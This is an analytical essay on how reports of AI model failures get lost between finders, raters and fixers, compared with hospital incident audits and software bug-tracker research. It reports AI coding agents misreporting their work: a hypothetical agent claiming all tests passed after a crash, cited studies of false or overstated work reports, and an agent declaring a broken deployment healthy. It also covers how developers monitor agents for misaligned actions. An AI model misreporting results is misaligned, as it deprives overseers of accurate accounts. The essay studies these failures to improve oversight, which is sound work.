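# What gets lost when AI model failures pass from the people who find them to those who rate and fix them

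## The path from a finding to a fix

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and monitor them afterwards, and both turn up unwanted behaviour. The person who notices this behaviour can seldom correct it. Typically, a tester or another employee (the finder) sees the model do something wrong, a second team (the rater) judges how much it matters, and a third (the fixer) retrains the model or changes the software around it. In a small company, one person may fill two of these roles. A handoff loss is information, urgency or responsibility that one team had about a failure and the next team did not receive or keep.

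Many finders work on a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail so that others can correct its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that such a team needs a process for tracking issues, ranking them by risk, mitigating them and checking that the repairs cause no new problems. Other finders come across a failure in passing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its *Risk Report: February 2026* that employees report odd behaviour with a thumbs-down button or in internal chat channels.

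The findings that matter most here are alignment failures, in which a model pursues a goal or acts in a way that its developers did not intend. Being unable to do a task is a different problem. Some alignment failures are also novel, meaning that they fit no category, test or severity rule the organisation already has.

### One finding, step by step

Suppose a red-teamer asks a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) to fix a bug. The test suite crashes halfway through, but the agent reports that every test passed. The red-teamer runs the same task four more times, and each time the agent describes the crash honestly.

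The case is invented, but real agents often misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 agents' reports on their own work in real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Most such claims are milder than a made-up test result. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and only 21 claims misreported the outcome of a check. Upstox, an Indian stockbroker that also publishes news, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as listing "falsifying the results of tools that fail" among the model's occasional behaviours.

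A finding can be lost as soon as it is discovered. The red-teamer caught the false claim before anyone relied on it, which makes it a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A finder who thinks only real damage deserves a report won't report it.

If the red-teamer does write a report, the rater needs the full log, the agent's closing message, the exact model version and the number of attempts, including the four in which nothing went wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location to make a repair, but most of the systems had a standard field only for the model's name. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, because reporters want a short form and recipients want a complete one. These systems were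 mostly for outsiders, whereas a colleague can answer a question about the version number if somebody thinks to ask.

Context can change what an event means. In an experiment from *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. A label based only on the log of the agent's actions marked nine of 12 runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit in its report. A rater who received the log without the report would have wrongly concluded that the agent had lied. In the invented case, a rater who received only the agent's message would conclude that the repair had succeeded.

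The finder's interpretation of the event is even more likely to be lost. The red-teamer may be alarmed because the agent seemed to invent evidence when a tool failed, but may also suspect that the agent picked up a genuine pass from an earlier run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates these two possibilities in papers written by AI research agents, where a wrong number may be one that no experiment produced or a real one attached to the wrong run, and argues that they have different causes and remedies. "Agent misreported test result" covers both possibilities and omits the red-teamer's alarm and doubt.

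The report now enters triage, the sorting of incoming reports by what they are, how urgent they are and who should handle them. The rater assigns a severity, meaning how bad the consequences are or could be. Severity is different from how likely the failure is and from how soon someone should fix it. Safety standards assess severity and likelihood separately before combining them into a level of risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A rater in a hurry may confuse the two and rate a failure as mild because it is rare, for example when a model makes a false report in one of five attempts and causes no damage.

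Knowing about similar events would help the rater most. If two other teams saw an agent make up a tool's output last month, the three sightings together suggest a pattern, but each looks like a fluke when they are in separate queues. According to the February report, Anthropic's staff are more likely to put a well-staffed effort behind major observed issues, and less likely to look into rarer failures with "no clear path to catastrophe". This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it most disadvantages a finding like this one, whose path to catastrophe is unclear partly because nobody has investigated it.

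A rater who cannot settle the matter can escalate it to people with more authority or a wider view. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out the options for outside evaluators working within a company: no formal procedure, a designated senior employee, an independent body such as the board, or a government. They recommend the senior employee, with the board or another oversight body for serious or unresolved concerns. Escalation determines who hears about the problem, but not what they do about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's "fast-track" process on this point. The process provided for urgent handling by a safety advisory group and coordination with the company's leadership, but did not specify what anyone would do about the risk.

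Next, someone has to own the repair. The cause of the invented failure might lie in the model's training, in the software that passes test output to the agent, or in the instructions that tell it to finish the job, and each may belong to a different team. Everyone can agree that the problem is real and still expect someone else to fix it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which grades groups of AI agents working on a medical prediction task, has a category for an agent that acknowledges a harm but assigns the fix to another role. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed published safety frameworks and laws and found that incident reporting is one of four duties with no named person or body to carry them out. Companies may well have undisclosed owners for these duties, as the analysis acknowledges.

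The fixer's first job is to reproduce the failure under known conditions. This requires the original instructions word for word, the same tools and the same model settings, because small differences in prompting and implementation can change evaluation results, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Even then, a failure that appears in only some runs may not recur when the fixer retries, so the problem described in the ticket may not seem to exist.

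Suppose the fixer does reproduce the failure and trains the model to report crashed test suites accurately. This repair matches the ticket, which was about crashed test suites. But the red-teamer had a broader worry, that the agent invents evidence whenever a tool fails. If that worry was lost two handoffs earlier, a competent fix can still leave most of the problem in place.

Retesting should catch this, if the tester knows the original concern and tries similar cases, such as a failed web search or a missing file. The decision to close the finding should depend on the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that companies write escalation, required responses and verification of remedies into their safety frameworks. A message announcing a fix does not verify it. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and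 declared production "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version and the new build had not started.

### Lost findings and overruled ones

A finding can fail to lead to a fix in several ways, which call for different remedies. A downgraded finding stays in the process at a lower severity than the full evidence warrants. A dropped finding leaves the process without a fix or a recorded decision to accept the risk. An overruled finding reaches someone with the authority to act, who understands it and decides not to.

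Only downgraded and dropped findings can be handoff losses. When a manager overrules a finding, the person responsible has received the information and used it. The decision may be terrible, but a better form or a fuller log would not have changed it. Any remedy lies in incentives, accountability or a different manager. Some downgrades are not handoff losses either, because a rater can have the whole file and still judge it badly.

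In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone who declined to act on a finding had understood it. An executive who read "agent misreported test result, low frequency" and declined to delay a release did not overrule the red-teamer's finding, because it never reached the executive. Written reasons help to tell these cases apart, and without them an outsider can hardly distinguish a considered refusal from a forgotten ticket. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and Ziosi and colleagues describe recording risk decisions as standard practice in risk management.

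Triage should discard duplicates, misreadings and complaints about behaviour that the developers intended. Majumdar and colleagues write that organisations "do not need to address every risk that red teamers identify". A low fix rate therefore doesn't by itself show that real failures were lost. A team that fixes 50 of 1,000 reports may have sorted them perfectly or discarded 200 real failures. To find out, someone has to re-rate a sample of the discarded reports with the full evidence.

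### What a false alarm costs

When a team investigates a report that turns out to be wrong, it has less time for other reports. Let *p* be the chance that a report describes a real failure, *L* the loss from missing that failure, and *c* the value of the resources needed for an investigation that would settle the question. Investigating is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 100 times *c*, a chance of just over 1% is enough. This argues for investigating nearly every report of a grave failure. But *c* includes the value of any work the team has to postpone, and nobody has a good estimate of *L* for a novel failure.

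As of February 2026, a model that Anthropic used to check its employees' coding agents for misaligned actions flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false positives and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. False alarms wear down the people who receive them. Anthropic says that when agents ask its staff to approve unusual commands, the review appears weak against even simple disguises, probably because the overwhelming majority of checks find nothing malicious.

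Better detection can reduce both misses and false alarms. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A plain request to the same underlying model caught 60%, with 79% of alarms correct. But when a failure is rare, even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real catches. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, and that the detector raised an alarm on roughly 2.2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in 1,000 were unfaithful and the detector performed equally well, 100,000 claims would yield 87 real catches and about 2,240 false alarms, or some 26 for every real catch. A rater would then be right to doubt any single report, including the true ones.

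### How modest losses compound

A whole class of findings can disappear even if no single step is disastrous. The table follows 100 ordinary and 100 novel findings, all real and worth fixing. The pass rates are all invented, and each applies only to the findings that passed the previous step.

| Step | Ordinary: pass rate | Ordinary: remaining | Novel: pass rate | Novel: remaining | Novel share of remainder |
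|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | – | 100 | – | 100 | 50% |
| A usable report reaches the rater | 0.9 | 90 | 0.6 | 60 | 40% |
| The rater gives it enough severity to earn work | 0.9 | 81 | 0.5 | 30 | 27% |
| The fixer accepts and reproduces it | 0.8 | 65 | 0.4 | 12 | 16% |
| A fix passes the retest | 0.8 | 52 | 0.6 | 7 | 12% |

Novel failures make up half of the findings but only about 12% of the fixes. The largest single loss, 40 of the original hundred, happens at reporting. At each step, a novel finding is at least half as likely to get through as an ordinary one, but these differences multiply across the steps, leaving it about one-seventh as likely to reach a fix.

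The people involved would have trouble seeing this from their own step in the process. The fixers in the last row receive 12 reproduced novel findings and repair seven, which looks like a respectable record. Improving only the worst step would not be enough. If novel findings passed reproduction at the ordinary rate of 0.8, about 14 of the hundred would reach a fix instead of seven, still far short of 52.

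### Why look at hospitals and software

AI companies have published little that would show whether real pass rates differ in this way. Anthropic wrote in its February report that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model's behaviour. In hospitals and software projects, too, staff or users report problems, others sort them and others fix them, and researchers have studied these settings for much longer.

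Neither hospital incidents nor software bugs are a perfect stand-in for model failures. Harm to a patient is usually visible, such as a fall or a wrong drug, so the argument starts from an event that everyone accepts. In the invented case, the repaired code might even have worked, leaving a false sentence in a log as the only trace. A software bug usually has a cause that a programmer can locate and change, but a model's behaviour comes from a vast number of learned numerical values, and there may be no faulty line to find. Hospital evidence is therefore likely to understate how hard an alignment failure is to notice, and software evidence is likely to understate how hard it is to pin down and repair.

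## What audits of hospital incident reports found

Most hospital incident reports start with a nurse who has seen something go wrong. Vincent (2007), in *Incident reporting and patient safety*, describes the usual form as some basic clinical details and a brief account of the incident. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, traced what happens to reports at a Canadian teaching hospital. An investigator receives an email about the report and can forward it to another department. Once the investigator closes the case, it goes to a central review that looks for problems affecting the whole hospital. Ideally, somebody learns from the incident, changes how staff work and tells the nurse.

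In hospitals, the nurse finds the problem, a safety officer or manager rates it, and the manager who can change the staffing, equipment or procedure fixes it. In some hospitals, the unit's manager both judges the report and plans the response, which removes a handoff but leaves managers judging problems in their own units. In others, the person who reports an incident also gives it its first severity score.

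### Comparing reports with patient records

To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers look for signs of harm in patients' records and then check whether anyone reported the harm. They usually count adverse events, which are injuries that are caused by medical care rather than the patient's illness and that lead to disability, death or a longer hospital stay.

Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, checked whether adverse events in patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals had also been reported. Nurses screened 5,375 records from 2004 for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Two physicians then independently reviewed the records with warning signs, and the reviews identified 498 adverse events. The researchers searched for the same events in 9,432 staff incident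 reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. They matched these documents to the records by patient, then compared dates and descriptions. They counted a report as a match if it plausibly described the adverse event or something that had led to it.

Only 18 of the 498 events (3.6%) appeared in any of the four systems. Staff had reported ten of them and patients or relatives nine, including one that both had reported.

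The true loss was probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers had to exclude 1,236 reports, including anonymous ones, and some of these may have described events in the sample. Doctors also discuss complications at regular meetings about deaths and injuries, and some of the hospitals recorded these meetings only on notepads. A surgical team might therefore have known about an event that never reached the safety office, which would be a failure to pass it on rather than a failure to notice it. The 3.6% figure also does not describe hospital patients in general, because nearly half of the sample had died in hospital.

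The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made two similar comparisons for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with 302 harm events that physicians had found in the records of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. These included temporary harm that needed treatment. Investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether its reporting systems contained it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

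Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. In the Dutch hospitals, reported events were somewhat more severe on average than unreported ones, but there were only 18 reported events, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The kind of event seems to have mattered more. Staff had reported all five falls with an injury in the US sample, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas fluid overload builds up gradually. Several administrators worried that under-reporting could draw resources towards events like falls and away from slower ones such as blood clots. A model's gradual drift from its instructions over a long task is more like fluid overload than a fall.

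The administrators thought that staff would not have considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because there was no obvious error, the harm was an expected side effect or the event was common. Unfamiliarity was not the main reason they gave for the missing reports. Only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of harm, produced a report. The administrators were guessing at their colleagues' reasons about two years later, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the pattern complicates the idea that novel failures are the most likely to go unreported, since people can also stop reporting a failure because they have seen it so often.

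Staff may also leave a problem unreported because they think it is a one-off. For *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 practitioners at an Ontario hospital. When they could solve a safety problem on the spot, most did so without reporting it. They considered near misses unworthy of a report and saw individual patients' problems as unique. This is closer to the situation of someone who sees a strange model failure once and does not know other teams have seen it too.

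### Did hospitals improve?

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. A companion memo, Maxwell (2025), *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, gives the sample as 299 harm events among 770 patients. Hospitals responded about 266 of these events and had captured 94 of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

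The fall in the share of events missed, from 86% to 49%, probably does reflect some improvement, as Maxwell writes ("suggests improvement"), but the two figures measure different things. The 2012 investigators counted events recorded in incident reporting systems, including departmental ones. The later investigators also counted events caught by other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often flagged the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare. Hospitals can catch more harm in these ways even if their staff are no more willing to report it.

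Staff still had trouble defining harm. They did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they could not separate another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

Reviewers of medical records can find only what staff wrote down, and physicians do not always agree on what counts as an adverse event. Both sets of audits looked for harm, so their capture rates don't cover near misses. A list of warning signs also works best for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. These audits therefore cannot show whether novel events go unreported more often than familiar ones, because record review may miss the novel events too.

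An AI company could copy this audit design by drawing a random sample of model transcripts, having independent readers look for failures, and checking how many of those failures anyone had reported. Transcripts would be a fuller record than most hospital notes, but the readers would still have trouble spotting failures they did not know to look for.

### After someone files a report

Of the 40 events in the 2012 investigation that hospitals had captured, staff had entered 29 in general systems that safety officers checked daily or at the end of each shift. They had entered the other 11 in departmental systems, such as infection logs, and the safety office usually learned of those only from periodic summaries. In one case, a nurse logged a pressure ulcer and the safety officers found out at the end of the month.

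HHS OIG obtained the complete forms for 19 of the 40 events. All 19 gave the date, location and type of event, but only ten covered possible contributing factors, which several administrators called the most useful information for preventing harm. For the other 21 events, the hospitals had not kept the full report and often had little more than the event's type and date.

Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events and changed a policy or practice after five, or 1.7% of the original 293. The rest weren't necessarily lost, since administrators said that most of the reports that led to no change had revealed no systemic problem. Some hospitals already had sensible precautions, such as special mattresses and rules for turning patients, and a few patients developed pressure ulcers anyway. A manager may be right to close such a report, but nobody independent checked these decisions. The decisions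 not to investigate the other 12 events are harder to defend. Administrators said they had suspected isolated incidents, but a hospital that doesn't investigate has little basis for knowing whether an incident is isolated.

Hospitals also failed to report some captured events outside the hospital, even when rules required it. Maxwell found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events captured in the later audit, and that hospitals had reported five. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed that the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission.

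### The most serious reports at Ninewells

*Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues, 2012) concentrated on the most serious incidents reported by staff in the surgical department of Ninewells Hospital in Dundee, Scotland. Staff reported 3,142 incidents between May 2004 and December 2009 and scored each from 1 to 5 for its consequences, including physical harm, cost and damage to the hospital's reputation. The 81 incidents that scored 4 or 5 were classed as "red" and had priority for a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why an incident happened.

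Of the 81 reports, 31 lacked vital information and 12 had poor descriptions. Staff who reported late tended to write worse reports. The researchers also interviewed people who had been involved, between two months and five years after the event, and 43% could not remember the full details or the incident at all. A later investigator therefore cannot count on the person who found the problem to supply details missing from the form.

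The department investigated 47 of the red incidents and put recommendations into practice after 12, according to the paper's results section, though the abstract says only that 12 "received recommendations". One investigation followed a keyhole hernia repair in which a trainee surgeon perforated the patient's bowel without anyone noticing. The department then required trainees to complete at least 100 supervised repairs before operating alone, and made it a rule to check the small bowel before closing. But nurses who had no part in the reports or investigations thought most changes dealt with only one aspect of a problem, as the narrow repair did in the invented coding-agent case.

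The counts below come from different starting points, so they are not four measurements of one process.

| Audit | Starting point | Captured | Investigated | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 498 adverse events | 18 | Not studied | Not studied |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 293 harm events | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 266 harm events | 94 | 17 of the 48 with enough information | 11 |
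| Khorsandi and colleagues | 81 red reports | All, by design | 47 | 12 |

At Ninewells, 19 of the 81 incidents rated red did not meet the hospital's own criteria for red. These ratings were too high, the opposite of what one would expect if hospitals lose serious findings through downgrading. Khorsandi and colleagues suggest that reporters were biased or did not know the criteria well. Worried reporters may also have chosen red because it made an investigation more likely.

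These errors are evidence against assuming that ratings always drift downwards, but they are weak evidence of whether ratings are more often too high or too low. The researchers reviewed only red reports, so they could not have found an incident that deserved red and got amber. If one in 160 of the other 3,061 reports should have been red, ratings that were too low would have been as common as those that were too high. The finders also scored these incidents themselves, whereas the worry about AI companies is mostly that a rater further from the event will mark it down. A finder can overrate an incident that a later rater then marks down.

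Over-rating some incidents may also have kept others from being investigated. There were only 47 investigations, so at least 15 of the 62 incidents correctly rated red did not get one.

### What managers planned, and what staff saw

*Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) gives a more favourable picture of how hospitals respond. Unit managers had documented a planned improvement for 83% of the 1,973 reports analysed, which came from two hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

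The managers had documented a plan for only 31 of the 45 reports of severe harm or death (69%), compared with 88% of reports of moderate harm and 82% of reports of no harm. Record-keeping may partly explain the gap, since a death could lead to a separate inquiry that never appears in the reporting system. The group is also small, and six more documented plans would have brought it level with the no-harm incidents.

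Managers also planned improvements less often for problems of work organisation and the environment (75%) than for accidents such as falls (89%). One likely reason is that a unit manager can order closer monitoring of a patient but may have no power to hire more nurses. Staff shortages were the largest group of red reports at Ninewells. Fixing such problems takes someone with more authority than the person who receives the report.

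Some of the plans counted in the 83% were modest. Over a third of the planned actions were aimed at staff, such as reminding them of a guideline, and nearly a third concerned patient care, often for the patient involved. Uibu and colleagues did not study whether managers carried out these plans.

Reporters in Finland were less impressed with the results. Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, surveyed health and social care staff in two regions. Of the 755 people who responded, 52 reporters described shortcomings in how managers handled reports. The researchers sorted their comments into 65 separate points:

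- 19 were that reports rarely led to concrete changes.
- 14 concerned a lack of shared discussion and learning.
- 12 were about missing feedback.
- Seven described blame or fear of consequences.
- Six complained of long delays.
- Four said that the people handling reports underestimated them.
- Three said that handling was not objective and depended on the manager.

One respondent wrote that "incidents and risks are often downplayed". Another described a manager from a different unit telling them to change what their report said. Such comments are the most direct testimony in these studies that people downgrade findings after hearing about them, but there were only four. The questionnaire was about the software and had no question on whether managers took reports seriously, so the comments can't show how often people underestimate risks. The respondents who made them may also have overestimated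 the risk, as some reporters at Ninewells did.

Managers who handled the reports also had complaints. The software sometimes sent a report to the wrong manager, and the right one could not see it until the first recipient forwarded it. A manager who knew that an incident had happened in another branch of the service could not forward the report to that branch's senior management. Some reports did not fit the available categories. For example, the severity scale did not entirely suit laboratory work. An AI company's ticketing system could have any of these problems, especially when the failure is novel.

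Poor handling of earlier reports can also keep staff from filing new ones. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of negative consequences and a lack of feedback and learning discourage staff from reporting.

### Collecting reports and learning from them

In 2008 the patient-safety researcher Kaveh Shojania described the "frustrating case" of incident reporting systems. Hewitt and colleagues summarise his main objections. First, doctors report too few incidents. Second, a rise in reports may reflect more harm or better reporting, because nobody knows how many incidents could have happened. Third, a hospital can meet a requirement to have a reporting system even if nobody acts on the reports.

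The American audits support the last objection. All 189 hospitals in the 2012 audit had a general reporting system, and together these systems captured 14% of the harm. Hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they were unlikely to examine how well such systems worked unless they came across a problem. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that inspectors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and act on it. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented that November.

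In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) describes reporting systems as one of the most widespread strategies for making healthcare safer, but argues that hospitals have invested in forms, categories and databases while neglecting to investigate incidents and improve care. A summary on the website of the organisation Patient Safety Learning reads, "we collect too much and do too little". If he is right, a campaign for more reports could make things worse by giving the same few investigators more to read.

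Defenders of reporting accept much of this but argue that reports can be useful despite a low capture rate. In *Incident reporting and patient safety*, Vincent calls the idea that reports should accurately reflect harm a "widespread misunderstanding". Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, agrees that they cannot measure error rates, compare organisations or track changes over time, but values them for showing how and why patients come to harm. For example, the hernia operation at Ninewells exposed a weakness in how surgeons trained, and the department could act on it without knowing how often trainees perforated a bowel. In the Dutch study, 332 patients had a report that matched none of the adverse events in their records, so staff and patients were also raising concerns that the record review missed.

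This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses reporting because it captures only 4% or 14% of harm. It doesn't answer Macrae's criticism, because a report can reveal a hazard only if somebody investigates it. Likewise, a single transcript of a model doing something alarming can be enough to show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of the Canadian hospital and found that the divisions used the same reporting system differently, which suggests that better software may not be what matters most. In general medicine, staff mostly reported falls and medication errors that had already happened. An individual manager investigated, and staff who filed reports heard little back. Staff in obstetrics and neonatology also reported near misses and poor communication. A team from several professions investigated, and staff could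 tell which incidents had led to particular changes. The researchers attribute the contrast to the influence of litigation, to whether different professions trained together, and to how the system was introduced, which was from the bottom up in obstetrics and neonatology and from the top down in general medicine. The interviews cannot establish that patients were safer in obstetrics and neonatology.

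## What bug-tracker records show about reports that are never fixed

Software projects keep far fuller records of their reports than the hospitals in the 2012 audit did, because their staff handle reports in a bug tracker, a shared database with a page for each reported fault. The page shows who reported the fault, which developer is now responsible for it (the assignee), how severe it is, whether it is still open and, if not, why it was closed. Microsoft's reasons for closing a report include "fixed", "by design", "won't fix" and "not reproducible". The tracker records the date of every change to these fields, so even years later a researcher can follow a report through each handover.

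Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann (2009), in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, print the history of one bug report from Eclipse, a program that developers use to write software. A developer received the report in October 2001 and closed it after seven months, giving the reason as "later". It would have stayed closed if a colleague had not revived it in September 2002 and given it to a second developer, who marked it resolved in April 2004.

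Bug-tracker histories begin only when someone files a report. *Not My Bug!* (Guo and Zimmermann, 2011) cites an earlier study of ten bugs, which found that people sometimes discuss the details before a report exists and that some information never reaches the tracker. Tracker data therefore cannot measure the kind of loss that was largest in the hospital audits, where staff saw harm and did not report it. The data is much better evidence of what happens after a report is filed.

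### Reports without an owner

Jeong and colleagues analysed 145,000 early reports from Eclipse and 300,000 from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. Nearly all drew some response, even if only a change of status. Of those that did, only 62% in Eclipse and 39% in Mozilla were ever assigned to a developer. Many of the others were presumably duplicates or mistakes, and some lacked the information needed to fix the bug.

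Even when a report was assigned to someone, the assignment took a long time. In Eclipse, the first response took 17 days on average and the assignment another 24. In Mozilla, the assignment came an average of 161 days after the first response. A few very slow cases can raise averages like these, but they show that a report can sit for months without anyone deciding not to fix it.

A report assigned to a team can also end up with nobody working on it, because each member can assume that a colleague has taken it. The reporter then has no particular person to ask about its progress. Montgomery (2025), in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, warns that such a bug may lose traceability and accountability.

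People who work with trackers seem less worried. For *Smells Depend on the Context*, Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 developers, managers and product owners from 19 companies about 31 practices that researchers regard as suspect, including assigning an issue to a team. Most of those who answered about team assignment disagreed that it was a problem, and some explained that their teams then pass the issue to a person. An AI company can safely send a report to "the post-training team" if somebody reads that team's queue every morning and hands out the work. Without such a person, the report leaves the rater's list and nobody is responsible for it.

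### Passing a report around

Jeong and colleagues found that 44% of resolved and verified bug reports in Eclipse, and 37% in Mozilla, had been reassigned at least once. They call this "tossing" and treat it mostly as waste, since each toss took an average of 50 days.

Guo and Zimmermann came to a more favourable view of reassignment from the records of Windows Vista, an operating system that more than 2,000 engineers wrote. They analysed every Vista bug report, read 50 that had changed hands more than five times, and asked experienced Microsoft staff why this happens. The 358 who replied gave five main reasons:

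- People were looking for the root cause.
- Nobody was sure which team owned the faulty part.
- The report was poor.
- Teams disagreed about the right fix.
- Colleagues were sharing out the work.

The most common reason for reassignment was the search for a cause. If a program crashes when a user clicks a button, for example, the report goes to the team that made the button. That team finds that the crash came from a layer underneath and passes the report down, perhaps through several more layers, with each person adding something to it. The typical Vista report was reassigned twice, and a rule against reassignment would have left many of these reports with someone who could not fix them.

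Vista reports that began with a loop, in which one developer passed the report to a second and immediately got it back, were 16% more likely to be fixed than the average Vista report. Staff explained that the report usually came back with better information, such as clearer steps for triggering the bug. Reports that ended with a loop were 3% to 12% less likely to be fixed than the average report with a loop anywhere in its history, depending on how many people were involved.

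The late loops may not themselves be why bugs go unfixed. Staff said that a report is often passed back and forth late in the process because a triage team has asked its sponsor to justify fixing the bug, which by then is already at risk of not being fixed. The result is an overruled finding if the sponsor makes the case and the triage team still refuses, or a handoff loss if the sponsor no longer has the evidence. The tracker shows the same sequence of names in both cases.

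Some loops come from disputes about ownership, which staff called "bug pong" or "hot potato". Guo and Zimmermann describe one in which a developer returned a report with the message "Dunno who gets this one, but it's not me." A fourth person eventually took the report and fixed the bug in two weeks. One respondent said that some teams play bug pong deliberately, to put off the work until the bug is bad enough for someone important to demand a fix. That tactic would be especially dangerous with an alignment failure that has so far produced only near misses.

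Still, most respondents to a follow-up survey called hot potatoes uncommon. On average they judged 17.6% of reassignments to be harmful, and the median answer was 10%. The respondents reassign bugs themselves, so they may have underestimated the harm, but their answers don't support the idea that every handover loses something.

A report that is rarely reassigned may still be neglected. Guo and Zimmermann found that reports with a low initial severity were less likely to be reassigned more than five times, and they suggest that many sat in a busy developer's queue. Staff also described "parking" a report with a colleague so that the workload looked balanced. A downgraded finding could therefore have few recorded reassignments because nobody was working on it.

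Reports from Microsoft employees trying out unfinished versions were also reassigned more often, 3.14 times on average, compared with 2.4 for bugs found by automated tests. A test targets a particular component, so its failure indicates who owns the bug. An employee who sees something odd in a product built by another department has to guess who should fix it. Reports of novel model failures are almost by definition like the employees' reports, because a person has to notice any failure that existing tests don't cover.

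### Routing by past experience

Jeong and colleagues proposed a statistical method for reducing these reassignments. For each person who held a report before it was fixed, the method counts how often that person's reports were eventually fixed by each fixer. If three reports passed through Chen, and Dana fixed two of them and Eli one, the method estimates a two-in-three chance that Dana will fix the next report that reaches Chen. The method is a Markov model because it ignores how the report reached Chen. In tests on the Eclipse and Mozilla records, it cut reassignments by up to 72%.

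Guo and Zimmermann object that the method may skip someone whose contribution was essential, because it sends a report to its final fixer through as few people as possible. Their finding about early loops supports this objection.

Novel failures are also difficult to route because the estimates come from past fixes, and a kind of failure that nobody has fixed before has none. Jeong and colleagues also discard rare routes to make the picture clearer, in one version keeping only those that reports had taken more than 25 times. This is reasonable for finding the usual owner of a display bug. An AI company that routed its reports this way would probably speed up the ordinary ones, but a novel one would go to whoever usually handles reports that look like it. If the coding agent's invented test result from the earlier example went to the team that maintains the test software, that team could truthfully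 reply that its software was working.

### The reporter's standing and the fixer's distance

Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010). Developers were more likely to fix a bug if its reporter had a better reputation, or if the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other.

It is tempting to conclude that developers listen to people they know and respect, and neglect strangers. That may be part of it, but look at how the researchers measured reputation in the 2011 study:

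reputation = (reporter's earlier bugs that someone fixed) ÷ (reporter's earlier bugs + 1)

This score is a track record, and the developers who read a report may never have looked at it. Someone who writes clear reports or reports only easy bugs will get more of them fixed, and so will have a higher score even if every developer ignores the reporter's name. The correlation therefore can't be used to separate favouritism from the effects of good reports and easy bugs. To separate them, a company would have to hide reporters' names from some of the people who rate their findings and compare the results.

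Reputation also had little to do with how often a report changed hands. In the 2011 model, the odds of a report being reassigned more than five times were only about 15% lower for a reporter whose bugs had nearly all been fixed than for one who had had none fixed. Organisational and physical distance were stronger predictors. The odds were about 40% lower if the reporter and the first assignee had the same manager, and about 23% lower if they worked in the same building. The researchers credit face-to-face conversation, which they say settles disagreements that would otherwise appear in the tracker as reassignments. But people on the same team also tend to report bugs in code they know, and they know who wrote it, so the right owner may simply have been obvious from the start.

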